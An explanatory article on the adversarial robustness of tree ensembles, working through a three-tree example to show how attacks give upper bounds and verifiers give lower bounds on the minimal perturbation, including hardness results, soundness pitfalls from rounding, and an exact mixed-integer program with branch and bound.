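# Upper and lower bounds on the adversarial robustness of tree ensembles: what attacks and verifiers each establish

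## The quantity being bounded: the smallest change that flips a prediction

A tree ensemble is a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees and predicts from the sum. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Like neural networks, tree ensembles have adversarial examples, which are altered inputs, often very close to the original, that the model classifies differently. A model's adversarial robustness at a given input is the size of the smallest change that alters its prediction. This size is called the minimal adversarial perturbation and written r*.

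Computing r* exactly can take a very long time, so researchers also bound it from above and below. An attack algorithm searches for an adversarial example close to the input, and the distance to any example it finds is an upper bound on r*. A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of the input, and any distance for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound. Both methods rely on the same geometry, which can be used to compute r* by hand when the model is small enough.

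### How a tree ensemble reaches a prediction

An input is a list of d numbers called features. A decision tree routes the input from a root node down to a leaf by a series of threshold tests, each on a single feature. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the input goes to a node's left child if the tested feature is at most the threshold, and to the right child otherwise. The number stored at the leaf it reaches is the tree's output.

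An ensemble of K trees runs every tree on the same input and adds the K leaf values. With two classes, the sign of the sum determines the prediction. With more than two, the ensemble has a group of trees for each class and predicts the class with the largest total. Chen and colleagues reduce this case to the two-class one by taking the trees of the current class and one rival class, reversing the sign of the leaf values in one group, and looking for a change of sign in the combined sum. The smallest r* over all rival classes is the r* of the full model, so the theory only needs to treat two classes.

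A model with two features and three trees is enough to show how the parts interact:

- Tree A gives +1.5 if x1 ≤ 0.4, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree B gives −1 if x1 ≤ 0.6, and +1.5 otherwise.
- Tree C gives +4 if x2 ≤ 0.2, −1 if x2 is above 0.2 and at most 0.7, and +1.5 if x2 is above 0.7.

At the input (0.5, 0.5), each tree gives −1, so the sum is −3. The prediction flips at any point where the sum is positive.

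### Boxes, and why gradients are of no use

The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because every test concerns one feature. The box has one interval for each feature and contains every combination of values from those intervals. Chen and colleagues compute the boxes from the root down, starting with the whole input space. When a node tests feature t against threshold η, its children inherit its box except for the interval for t, which is capped at η for the left child and starts at η for the right child.

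Suppose the root of tree C tests x2 ≤ 0.2. Its right child then has the interval (0.2, ∞) for x2, where the round bracket excludes 0.2. A second test, x2 ≤ 0.7, splits this into (0.2, 0.7] and (0.7, ∞), where the square bracket includes 0.7. The tree never tests x1, so x1 may take any value in all three leaves. Trees that test a combination of several features have slanted regions instead of boxes, but *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) notes that such trees are rare in ensembles, partly because they take a lot of computation to build.

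The ensemble's sum stays constant as long as the input stays in the same leaf of every tree. In the example, the sum is −3 at every point with x1 in (0.4, 0.6] and x2 in (0.2, 0.7], and it jumps to −0.5 just past x1 = 0.6.

The standard attacks on neural networks fail on tree ensembles because they follow the gradient, the vector of slopes that shows how the model's error responds to a small change in each feature. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its slope, and projected gradient descent repeats such steps while keeping the input within the allowed distance. *Soft Learning* (2026) explains that a function that is constant on cells has zero slope inside every cell, so neither method gets any signal from it. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the gradient does not show which directions are useful.

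A tree ensemble can resist gradient-based attacks without being robust. *Soft Learning* proves what it calls "partial adversarial immunity" for mixtures in which piecewise-constant models hold most of the weight, but the theorem assumes that the altered input stays in its original cell, where those models' outputs cannot change. The paper acknowledges that the result covers only gradient-based attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers, describes boosted trees from the XGBoost library as highly susceptible to Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradient. In one of its experiments, accuracy under that attack fell to 0.07 at the largest perturbation size, even after retraining on altered inputs.

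Kantchelian and colleagues compared the robustness of seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, among the lowest in the comparison, but they were the least robust under every measure of distance.

Tree ensembles are not always fragile, though. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports a random forest and an XGBoost model that still detected 99.8% and 99.3% of malicious network flows after perturbation at a budget of 0.5. The attack tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed interval, so it could have missed a narrow box in between. The researchers therefore also ran an exact search, which confirmed the robustness within the changes they allowed. The two findings are compatible because r* depends on the trained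 model, the input and how the change is measured, and knowing that a model consists of trees reveals very little about r*.

### Measuring a change

Write δ for the list of changes to the features. Three norms, or measures of the size of δ, are standard:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
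- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

A change of 0.1 in x1 and 0.2 in x2 has size 0.3 in L1, about 0.224 in L2 and 0.2 in L∞. Kantchelian and colleagues also use L0, which counts the changed features regardless of how far each one moves. They observe that minimising L1 favours changes concentrated in a few features, while minimising L∞ favours small changes spread over many. The choice of norm matters much less when all features are binary, because L1 and L2 then depend only on the number of changed features, and the smallest change that flips a prediction always has size 1 in L∞.

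The norms also differ in whether they let features change independently. Under L∞ with radius ε, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others, whereas under L1 or L2 the features share one budget, so changing one leaves less for the rest. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the independence under L∞ as the reason it is the easier case for models that test one feature at a time.

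All of these norms except L0 depend on the units of the features. Chen and colleagues rescale their data to run from 0 to 1 to make perturbations comparable across datasets. On that scale, an L∞ distance of 0.2 is a fifth of a feature's range.

With a norm chosen, the definition for a classifier f and an input x0 is

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x0 + δ) ≠ f(x0).

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call the same quantity the robustness radius, and Kantchelian and colleagues call the task of finding it the optimal evasion problem. The yes-or-no version of this problem is to decide whether any adversarial example lies within a fixed radius ε. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes this version as potentially much easier, because it only requires showing whether a solution exists, not finding the smallest one.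 Chen and colleagues point out that a binary search over ε recovers r* from the yes-or-no answers.

### From infinitely many inputs to finitely many boxes

As written, the definition ranges over infinitely many changes δ. The boxes reduce it to a finite list.

Each input reaches one leaf in every tree. A leaf tuple consists of one leaf from each tree, and the inputs that reach all of its leaves form the intersection of those leaves' boxes. This intersection is also a box, possibly empty, because the intersection of intervals is an interval. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, call a tuple valid if at least one input reaches it, meaning that the intersection is not empty. For boxes, it is enough that every two of them overlap. Chen and colleagues call a tuple valid only if some input within a stated radius reaches it.

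A valid tuple fixes all K leaf values, hence the sum, hence the prediction. So r* is the distance from x0 to the nearest non-empty box with a different prediction:

r* = min dist(x0, B(C)) over all valid tuples C with f(C) ≠ f(x0),

where B(C) is the box of the tuple C and f(C) is the prediction throughout it. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for any classifier that is constant on finitely many convex regions, nearest-neighbour classifiers among them. In their general setting, each region calls for a small optimisation problem of its own. For a box there is a formula.

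For each feature, the gap between x0 and the box is zero if x0 lies within the box's interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearest end of that interval. The distance from x0 to the box is the norm of the vector of gaps. No point in the box is closer, because every point in it differs from x0 by at least the gap in each feature. Moving each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearest end gives a point at exactly this distance. Wang and colleagues give this rule for every Lp norm, including L0 and L∞. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of features.

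### The example solved by hand

Trees A, B and C have 2, 2 and 3 leaves, which makes 12 leaf tuples. Three are invalid because they combine tree A's +1.5 leaf, which requires x1 ≤ 0.4, with tree B's +1.5 leaf, which requires x1 > 0.6. The other nine correspond to the boxes below, with L∞ distances measured from (0.5, 0.5).

| x1 | x2 | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Sum | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
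| at most 0.4 | at most 0.2 | +1.5 | −1 | +4 | +4.5 | 0.3 |
| at most 0.4 | (0.2, 0.7] | +1.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| at most 0.4 | above 0.7 | +1.5 | −1 | +1.5 | +2 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.6] | at most 0.2 | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 | 0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.6] | (0.2, 0.7] | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6] | above 0.7 | −1 | −1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| above 0.6 | at most 0.2 | −1 | +1.5 | +4 | +4.5 | 0.3 |
| above 0.6 | (0.2, 0.7] | −1 | +1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
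| above 0.6 | above 0.7 | −1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +2 | 0.2 |

Five boxes have a positive sum, three at distance 0.3 and two at distance 0.2, so r* = 0.2. In both of the nearest boxes, tree C switches to its upper leaf and one other tree also switches leaves, A on the left or B on the right.

Neither half of that combination flips the prediction alone. Flipping A or B requires a change of only 0.1, and flipping C upward requires 0.2, but either leaves the sum at −0.5. Once x2 has moved by 0.2, moving x1 by 0.1 does not increase the L∞ distance, which counts only the largest change. Tree C can also flip the prediction by itself through its +4 leaf, but reaching that leaf requires a change of 0.3.

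Including invalid tuples can underestimate the smallest change that flips the prediction. With A and B both at +1.5 and C left at −1, the sum would be +2, and each of the two flips needs a move of only 0.1. But x1 cannot move left and right at once, so counting this tuple would wrongly give 0.1, half the true value.

The nearest box can depend on the norm. In L2, the same two boxes are still nearest, at a distance of about 0.224. In L1, their distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which ties them with the box that flips C alone through its +4 leaf. In L0, that box is nearest because reaching it changes only one feature instead of two.

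### A minimum that no point attains

Strictly, r* = 0.2 is an infimum, the greatest number that no adversarial distance falls below, although most papers write "min". The point (0.4, 0.7) is at distance exactly 0.2, but tree C sends x2 = 0.7 to its middle leaf, and the sum there is −0.5. To flip the prediction, x2 has to exceed 0.7, and there is no smallest number above 0.7. Adversarial examples therefore exist at every distance greater than 0.2, but not at 0.2 itself.

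This happens because the boxes are half-open. Each box includes its upper edge but not its lower one, so an input moving down into a box can stop on the edge, while an input moving up must go past it. In L1, the example does attain its minimum of 0.3, at (0.5, 0.2), because tree C's lowest box includes x2 = 0.2. Which edge is open is a matter of convention. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) sends an input that equals the threshold to the right, which makes the upper edge the open one.

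Software handles this by stepping slightly past the edge. Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001, about the size of their solver's numerical tolerance, and Zhang and colleagues describe a similar small step for entering a box from below. A computed optimum may therefore be slightly larger than r*. The difference is negligible compared with 0.2, but it can matter when two methods disagree in the fourth decimal place.

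The size of the list is a much bigger obstacle than its edges. Yang and colleagues bound the number of regions for T trees with L leaves each by L^T. One of the handwritten-digit models that Zhang and colleagues attack uses 400 trees of depth 8 for a single pair of classes. A tree of that depth can have 256 leaves, so the bound is 256^400, a number with 964 digits. Many of those tuples are invalid, but the problem is NP-complete in general, and no known method avoids exponential time on every ensemble.

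## What an adversarial example proves and what a certificate proves

Attacks and verifiers both address whether any adversarial example lies within distance ε of x0. An attack searches for one, and a single example is enough to prove that the answer is yes. Proving that the answer is no means ruling out all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance, so a verifier has to cover every box that they fall in.

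### Why r* lies between the two bounds

By definition, r* is the infimum of the distances from x0 to all adversarial examples. If an attack returns an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x0) at distance r̄ from x0, then r̄ is one of these distances, so r* ≤ r̄.

Now suppose a verifier proves that f(x′) = f(x0) for every x′ at distance r̲ or less. Then every adversarial example lies farther away than r̲, which makes r̲ a lower bound on all their distances. The infimum is the greatest lower bound, so r̲ cannot exceed r*. Together:

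r̲ ≤ r* ≤ r̄.

The upper bound holds as long as the model classifies x′ differently, even if the attack found x′ by guessing at random, but the lower bound holds only if the verifier's proof is correct.

Both bounds must also refer to the same model, input and norm. In the three-tree example, r* is 0.2 in L∞ and about 0.224 in L2, so an L∞ upper bound of 0.21 and an L2 lower bound of 0.22 would both be correct, even though the lower bound is larger. If r̲ exceeds r̄ when all three match, at least one of the two programs has a bug.

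Valid bounds are easy to get, but they are useful only if they are close to r*. Zero is always a valid lower bound, because the only input at distance 0 is x0 itself. The distance from x0 to any training example that the model puts in another class is a valid upper bound.

### Four outcomes

A deliberately crude attack and a deliberately crude verifier, applied to the three-tree model at (0.5, 0.5), produce every possible outcome. The attack changes one feature at a time, tries every value within the radius, and fails if none flips the prediction. The verifier adds up the largest leaf value that each tree can reach within the radius. No input within the radius can have a higher sum, so the verifier certifies the radius if the total is negative and returns "unknown" otherwise.

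| L∞ radius | Adversarial example within it? | Attack | Sum of the trees' maxima | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | fails | −3 | certifies |
| 0.15 | no | fails | +2 | unknown |
| 0.25 | yes | fails | +4.5 | unknown |
| 0.35 | yes | succeeds, at distance 0.3 | +7 | unknown |

**The attack succeeds.** At radius 0.35, the attack lowers x2 to 0.2, which switches tree C to its +4 leaf. This proves that r* is at most 0.3, so the model is not robust at any radius of 0.3 or more. It does not prove that 0.3 is the minimum, and the true value in this example is 0.2.

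When the verifier certifies a radius, the certificate covers every input within it, including inputs that no existing attack would try. This verifier succeeds up to a radius of 0.1, so r̲ = 0.1. The result applies only to this one input, and it does not show that the prediction there is correct. A classifier with two or more classes cannot have a certificate of some fixed radius at every input. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) notes that there are always inputs right beside the boundary between two classes.

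Neither a failed attack nor a verifier result of "unknown" proves anything about the model. At both radii 0.15 and 0.25, the attack fails and the verifier returns "unknown", yet the model is robust at 0.15 and not at 0.25. The attack fails at 0.25 because the prediction flips only when both features move. If an attack has usually come close to r* on similar models, its failure is some evidence of robustness, but not proof.

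A failed search for an adversarial example proves robustness if the search was exhaustive. VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, enumerates the feasible combinations of paths through the trees and checks the output for each. If one violates the property, VoTE stops with "FAIL" and returns the corresponding box of inputs and its output as a counterexample. If none does, VoTE has proved that the property holds.

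An exact method that stops early may give only one of the bounds. Kantchelian and colleagues ran their exact solver on a boosted model that had been hardened by training on adversarial examples, and it had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. So they reported the best adversarial examples found within an hour, which give upper bounds on r*.

In L1, L2 and L∞, the hardened model's upper bounds were well below the original boosted model's exact minima, so hardening did make the model less robust in those norms. The evidence is weaker for their other conclusion, that the hardened model is more robust in L0 than the previous leader, a support vector machine. The L0 figures for both models are upper bounds, and a larger upper bound can mean either a more robust model or a less successful search.

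### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every region it certifies is free of adversarial examples. It is complete if it certifies every region that is free of them. The crude verifier is sound but not complete, since it returns "unknown" at radius 0.15.

For some properties, VoTE first runs a quick check based on the same kind of bound. The check looks at each leaf once, so its running time grows linearly with the number of trees. Each tree's output lies between its smallest and largest leaf values, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove the bound sound by adding these inequalities over all the trees. They describe the check as "sound, but not complete" because a property may still hold when the check does not pass. In that case, VoTE has to go through the combinations.

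*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) proves that the leaf tuples its verifier, Veritas, can list are exactly the valid ones. Leaving out a valid tuple could hide an adversarial example and make the verifier unsound, while including an invalid tuple can only make it too cautious. The crude verifier is too cautious at radius 0.15 because its total of +2 comes from the invalid tuple with trees A and B both at +1.5.

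### Smaller is better for an attack, larger for a verifier

Attacks give upper bounds on r* and verifiers give lower bounds. For the same model and input, the tightest bounds are therefore the smallest attack result and the largest verifier result.

A single ranking of attacks and verifiers would therefore be meaningless. A verifier that always returned 0 would come first if smaller numbers ranked higher, and an attack that returned a very distant adversarial example could come first if larger numbers did. Zhang and colleagues compare attacks in their main tables and put the verifiers' results in an appendix, on the grounds that the two are not directly comparable.

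A developer will overestimate a model's robustness by relying on a weak attack and underestimate it by relying on a weak verifier.

The words "upper" and "lower" can be confusing because Devos and colleagues use them for bounds on the ensemble's output within a region, not on a distance. If the output at x0 is negative and the upper bound on the output within radius ε is also negative, then no input in that region flips the prediction, so the upper bound on the output gives a lower bound of ε on r*.

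### Why a "yes" is easier to check than a "no"

Complexity theory describes this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems, NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

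To prove that an adversarial example exists, it is enough to show one. Checking it means running the model on it, which takes time at most proportional to the model's size. With 400 trees of depth 8, this takes at most 3,200 threshold tests and a sum of 400 numbers.

Finding an adversarial example can be hard. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree ensemble gives a positive sum for some input. They translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into trees. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", and each condition is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

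The translation uses one feature for each variable, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes one tree. Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate this with a clause from an instance with 13 clauses. With the variables renamed, it reads "a or not b or c". Only one combination makes it false: a false, b true and c false. The tree tests for that combination:

1. If a > 0.5, the output is +1. Otherwise, go to step 2.
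2. If b ≤ 0.5, the output is +1. Otherwise, go to step 3.
3. If c > 0.5, the output is +1. Otherwise, the output is −13.

If an assignment satisfies all 13 clauses, every tree gives +1 and the sum is 13. If it violates a clause, that clause's tree gives −13 and the other 12 add at most 12, so the sum is at most −1. The ensemble can therefore reach a positive sum exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution. The translation takes time proportional to the length of the list, so a fast method for deciding whether an ensemble can reach a positive sum would solve 3-SAT quickly.

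The problem remains hard even when the search is restricted to a small radius. The input with every feature at exactly 0.5 stands for "all variables false". If this assignment satisfies the clauses, the instance is solved. If not, the sum is negative, and raising the right features by any amount, however small, can reach any other assignment. Deciding whether this input is robust within an L∞ radius of 0.001 is therefore as hard as 3-SAT.

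A certificate for that input would prove that the 3-SAT instance is unsatisfiable. A solution is a short proof that an instance is satisfiable, but no known form of proof is short for every unsatisfiable instance. Robustness therefore has no known short proof in general. If every unsatisfiable instance had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

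*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for random forests directly. The problem is to decide whether a forest always predicts the same class when some binary features are fixed and the others vary freely. This is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP. For a single tree it takes only polynomial time, because only the leaves compatible with the fixed values need checking.

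Some tasks require both kinds of proof. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) considers whether a set of fixed features is a minimal explanation of a prediction. This requires proving that the fixed features force the prediction, which is a coNP problem, and that no feature in the set is superfluous, which can be shown with a counterexample for each feature. The combined problem is complete for D^P, the class of problems that pair an NP condition with a coNP condition.

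The asymmetry is in how hard a proof is to check. Finding one can be hard for both attacks and verifiers, because an attack that never missed an adversarial example would have to solve the same NP-complete problem as a complete verifier. Many robust inputs also have short certificates. For the three-tree model at radius 0.05, the certificate is a sum of three numbers. At radius 0.15, it is a list of three boxes with sums of −0.5, −3 and −0.5.

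NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles from ordinary training may be easier. Even so, verification time can rise steeply as ensembles grow. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tests on detecting vehicle collisions, verifying a random forest took five to seven times longer with 25 trees than with 20. At depth 20, the time rose from 367 to 2,520 seconds. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also reports that verification time grew exponentially with model size.

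*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) identifies a restricted class of tree ensembles for which exact verification takes polynomial time.

### What each claim depends on in practice

Anyone with access to the deployed model can check an adversarial example without knowing how the attack found it. They run the model on x0 and x′, compare the predictions and measure the distance. This check also exposes numerical mistakes. Suppose an attack sets x2 to 0.700000001 to get past the threshold of 0.7, but the deployed system stores both numbers in 32 bits. The two numbers round to the same value, so the input stays in the middle leaf and the example fails.

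A certificate has no equally simple test. Running the model on a million inputs within the radius and seeing no change is only a failed attack, because an untested input could still change the prediction. Confidence in the certificate therefore depends on the verifier's mathematics, code and arithmetic.

The mathematics can contain gaps. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's soundness proof for the quick bound allows a final processing step if it is monotonic, meaning here that raising the total for every class never lowers the output for any class. They say softmax, which converts class totals into probabilities, meets this condition. It does not, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so when one rises, another must fall.

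Suppose the totals for two classes each range from 0 to 1. Softmax gives each class 0.5 when both totals are at their lowest and when both are at their highest. The bound would therefore fix both probabilities at 0.5, but totals of 1 and 0 give the first class about 0.73. The proof still works for random forests, where the final step divides by the number of trees. For boosted models, a verifier can avoid the problem by working with the totals before softmax.

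Bugs in a verifier are hard to notice because difficult test cases usually have no known answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that a claim of robustness is difficult to check when no tool can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 neural networks trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks. A verifier that certifies a region around one of these hidden counterexamples must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three established verifiers for neural networks. For tree ensembles small enough to solve exactly, a certified radius above r* similarly reveals an error.

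Rounding is a further source of error, because most proofs assume exact real numbers while deployed models round after each operation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) finds that rounding invalidates the soundness claims of a wide range of certification programs. It proposes interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range wide enough to contain the rounding error.

This remedy depends on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that such an interval contains the deployed network's output if the network performs the operations in the same order as the verifier. Otherwise, the output can fall outside the interval. Order can matter for tree ensembles too, because programs may add up the leaf values in different ways. VoTE uses the same arithmetic as the libraries whose models it checks. It uses 32-bit numbers and, for random forests, adds up the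 trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that other libraries may use 64 bits or divide each output before adding.

Rounding seems to pose little danger to certificates for ordinary models. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) finds that rounding errors in naturally trained 32-bit neural networks are tiny and that most certificates have slack. It also produced false certificates, but for a network with 98.33% test accuracy whose weights an adversary had manipulated. In a tree ensemble, rounding the sum can change the prediction only in boxes where the sum is very close to zero. In the three-tree model, no sum is closer to zero than −0.5.

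A tiny discrepancy at a threshold can send an input to another leaf and change the sum by a large amount. When an input's value equals the threshold, Chen and colleagues send the input left, and Devos and colleagues send it right. Under the first rule, a verifier can correctly certify the three-tree model at radius 0.2, including the edge of the region. Under the second, the point (0.35, 0.7) reaches tree C's upper leaf and has a sum of +2, so the same certificate would be false.

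A mismatch in precision has the same effect even if both programs use the first rule. The threshold 0.7 becomes about 0.69999999 when stored in 32 bits. If the deployed model compares this threshold with a 64-bit input of 0.7, the input is larger and goes to the upper leaf.

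## Computing the exact minimum with a mixed-integer program

The three-tree model has only nine non-empty boxes, so a short table was enough to find r*. A table for hundreds of trees would be too large to write out, but a set of linear constraints can describe all of its rows at once. Kantchelian and colleagues use such constraints to express the search for the nearest box as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The size of the program grows only in proportion to the size of the model. If a general-purpose solver runs to completion on the program, it returns r* up to a small numerical tolerance.

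### Describing an input by the tests it passes

The program has no variable for the altered input itself. It has a predicate variable for each threshold test, which is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. The three-tree model needs four:

- p1 for x1 ≤ 0.4
- p2 for x1 ≤ 0.6
- q1 for x2 ≤ 0.2
- q2 for x2 ≤ 0.7

The original input (0.5, 0.5) has p1 = 0, p2 = 1, q1 = 0 and q2 = 1. Nodes with the same test share one variable, even if they are in different trees.

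The program also has a leaf variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. These variables are a1 and a2 for tree A's leaves (+1.5 and −1), b1 and b2 for tree B's (−1 and +1.5), and c1, c2 and c3 for tree C's (+4, −1 and +1.5). Kantchelian and colleagues let them take any value from 0 to 1, because the constraints below force them to 0 or 1 once the predicate variables are integers. The solver then has fewer variables to branch on, which shortens the search.

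For a model with 400 trees of depth 8, the program has up to 102,000 predicate variables and 102,400 leaf variables.

### The constraints

An input with x1 ≤ 0.4 also has x1 ≤ 0.6, so no input has p1 = 1 and p2 = 0. The constraint p1 ≤ p2 excludes that combination, which removes the invalid tuples with trees A and B both at +1.5. The constraint q1 ≤ q2 enforces the same ordering for the second feature. A feature with K different thresholds needs K − 1 such inequalities.

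**Leaves and tests.** The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. At a tree's root, the predicate variable equals the sum of the leaf variables on the side where the test is true. Trees A and B consist of a root and two leaves, so

a1 = p1, a2 = 1 − p1, b1 = p2, b2 = 1 − p2.

Tree C has a second node below its root. The root gives c1 = q1 and c2 + c3 = 1 − q1, and the lower node gives

c2 ≤ q2 and c3 ≤ 1 − q2.

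These last two are inequalities because an input may never reach the lower node. If x2 ≤ 0.2, then q2 = 1, but c2 and c3 must both be 0. If q1 and q2 are both 0, the first inequality forces c2 to 0, which leaves c3 = 1.

**Misclassification.** The original sum is negative, so the altered input needs a sum of at least zero:

1.5a1 − a2 − b1 + 1.5b2 + 4c1 − c2 + 1.5c3 ≥ 0.

For whole-number solutions, c2 = q2 − q1 and c3 = 1 − q2. Substituting these and the equations for trees A and B gives

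2.5p1 − 2.5p2 + 5q1 − 2.5q2 + 2 ≥ 0.

The left side is −3 at the original input, as it should be. It is +2 when p1 = p2 = 1 and q1 = q2 = 0, which is the box where x1 is at most 0.4 and x2 is above 0.7.

The constraint allows a sum of exactly zero, although Kantchelian and colleagues' classifier predicts the positive class only for sums above zero. No box in the example has a sum of zero, but in a model with such a box, the solver could return an input whose prediction has not changed. Running the model on that input would reveal the error.

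Further constraints can keep the altered input realistic. Suppose K binary features encode a category, so that exactly one of them is 1 in any real input. Kantchelian and colleagues enforce this by requiring exactly K − 1 of the K "below 0.5" tests to be true. The solver then finds the smallest change that gives a well-formed input, which may be larger than the unrestricted r*.

### The distance as a weighted sum

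The predicate variables fix the interval that each feature falls in, and the interval fixes the gap from the original value. The gap can therefore be written as a weighted sum of predicate variables plus a constant. For x2, the sum w1·q1 + w2·q2 + w3 has to match three known gaps:

- With x2 above 0.7, both variables are 0 and the gap is 0.2, so w3 = 0.2.
- With x2 in (0.2, 0.7], only q2 is 1 and the gap is 0, so w2 = −0.2.
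- With x2 at most 0.2, both variables are 1 and the gap is 0.3, so w1 = 0.3.

The gap in x2 is thus 0.3q1 + 0.2(1 − q2). The same steps give 0.1p1 + 0.1(1 − p2) for x1. Each norm combines the two in its own way:

| Norm | What the solver minimises | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | p1 + (1 − p2) + q1 + (1 − q2) | 1 |
| L1 | 0.1p1 + 0.1(1 − p2) + 0.3q1 + 0.2(1 − q2) | 0.3 |
| L2 | 0.01p1 + 0.01(1 − p2) + 0.09q1 + 0.04(1 − q2) | 0.05, whose square root is 0.224 |
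| L∞ | z, with z ≥ 0.1p1 + 0.1(1 − p2) and z ≥ 0.3q1 + 0.2(1 − q2) | 0.2 |

For L2, the program minimises the squared distance because it is the sum of the squared gaps. The maximum in L∞ is not linear, so the program adds a variable z and one constraint per feature that keeps z at least as large as that feature's gap. Minimising z then brings it down to the largest gap.

The guard value of 0.0001 enters through these weights and raises the example's L∞ optimum to 0.2001. The error matters more when r* is small. Chen and colleagues report an average r* of 0.00076 for a boosted model trained on the webspam dataset, so a guard of 0.0001 is about 13% of that.

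### The linear relaxation

Whole-number variables make the program hard. If the predicate variables may take any value from 0 to 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program, called the linear relaxation, which can be solved in polynomial time. Every solution of the original program is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on r*.

The L∞ relaxation of the example is small enough to solve by hand. The misclassification constraint is the same as

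2.5[p1 + (1 − p2)] + 5q1 + 2.5(1 − q2) ≥ 3,

which means that the changes together have to raise the sum by 3. For a given z, the first feature's constraint allows p1 + (1 − p2) to reach 10z, which raises the sum by 25z. In the second feature, moving down is the better bargain, because it raises the sum by 5 for a distance of 0.3, while moving up raises it by 2.5 for a distance of 0.2. So q1 goes up to z/0.3 and adds about 16.7z. The total of 41.7z reaches 3 at z = 0.072.

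The true minimum is 0.2, so this bound is little more than a third of it. The relaxed solution has p1 = 0.72 and q1 = 0.24, with p2 and q2 at 1. It places tree A 72% in one leaf and 28% in the other, and counts only 72% of the distance needed to change leaves. In the real model, moving x1 by 0.072 has no effect, because tree A's output changes only when x1 reaches 0.4.

### Branch and bound

Solvers get from the relaxation to the exact answer with a method called branch and bound. The solver picks a predicate variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, fixing the variable at 0 in one half and at 1 in the other. It then solves the relaxation of each half and splits again where necessary.

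A subproblem needs no further splitting if its relaxation has no solution, if the relaxed solution is an integer solution, or if its relaxation value is no better than the value of the best integer solution found so far. Throughout the search, that best value is an upper bound on r*. The smaller of that value and the smallest relaxation value among the open subproblems is a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, their shared value is exactly r*.

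In the example, one possible run looks like this:

| Step | Fixed so far | Relaxation value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.072 | 0.072 | none yet |
| 2 | q1 = 1 | 0.3, whole | 0.072 | 0.3 |
| 3 | q1 = 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 4 | q1 = 0, q2 = 1 | no solution | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 5 | q1 = 0, q2 = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | q1 = 0, q2 = 0, p1 = 1 | 0.2, whole | 0.2 | 0.2 |

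Step 2 finds the box that flips tree C through its +4 leaf. Step 4 covers the inputs that leave tree C unchanged, and none of them flips the prediction. In step 5, the relaxation may still return a fractional p1, so the run needs step 6. The solver can drop the case p1 = 0 because it can't give less than 0.2.

Stopping this run after step 3 would leave a valid adversarial example at distance 0.3 and a valid proof that r* is at least 0.08. Reporting 0.3 as r* would overstate the model's robustness by half.

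Solvers usually report the gap, which is the difference between the two bounds divided by the upper bound. After step 3 the gap is 73%. A run normally ends when the gap falls below a preset tolerance, so even a finished run gives a result that is exact only to within that tolerance and the guard value.

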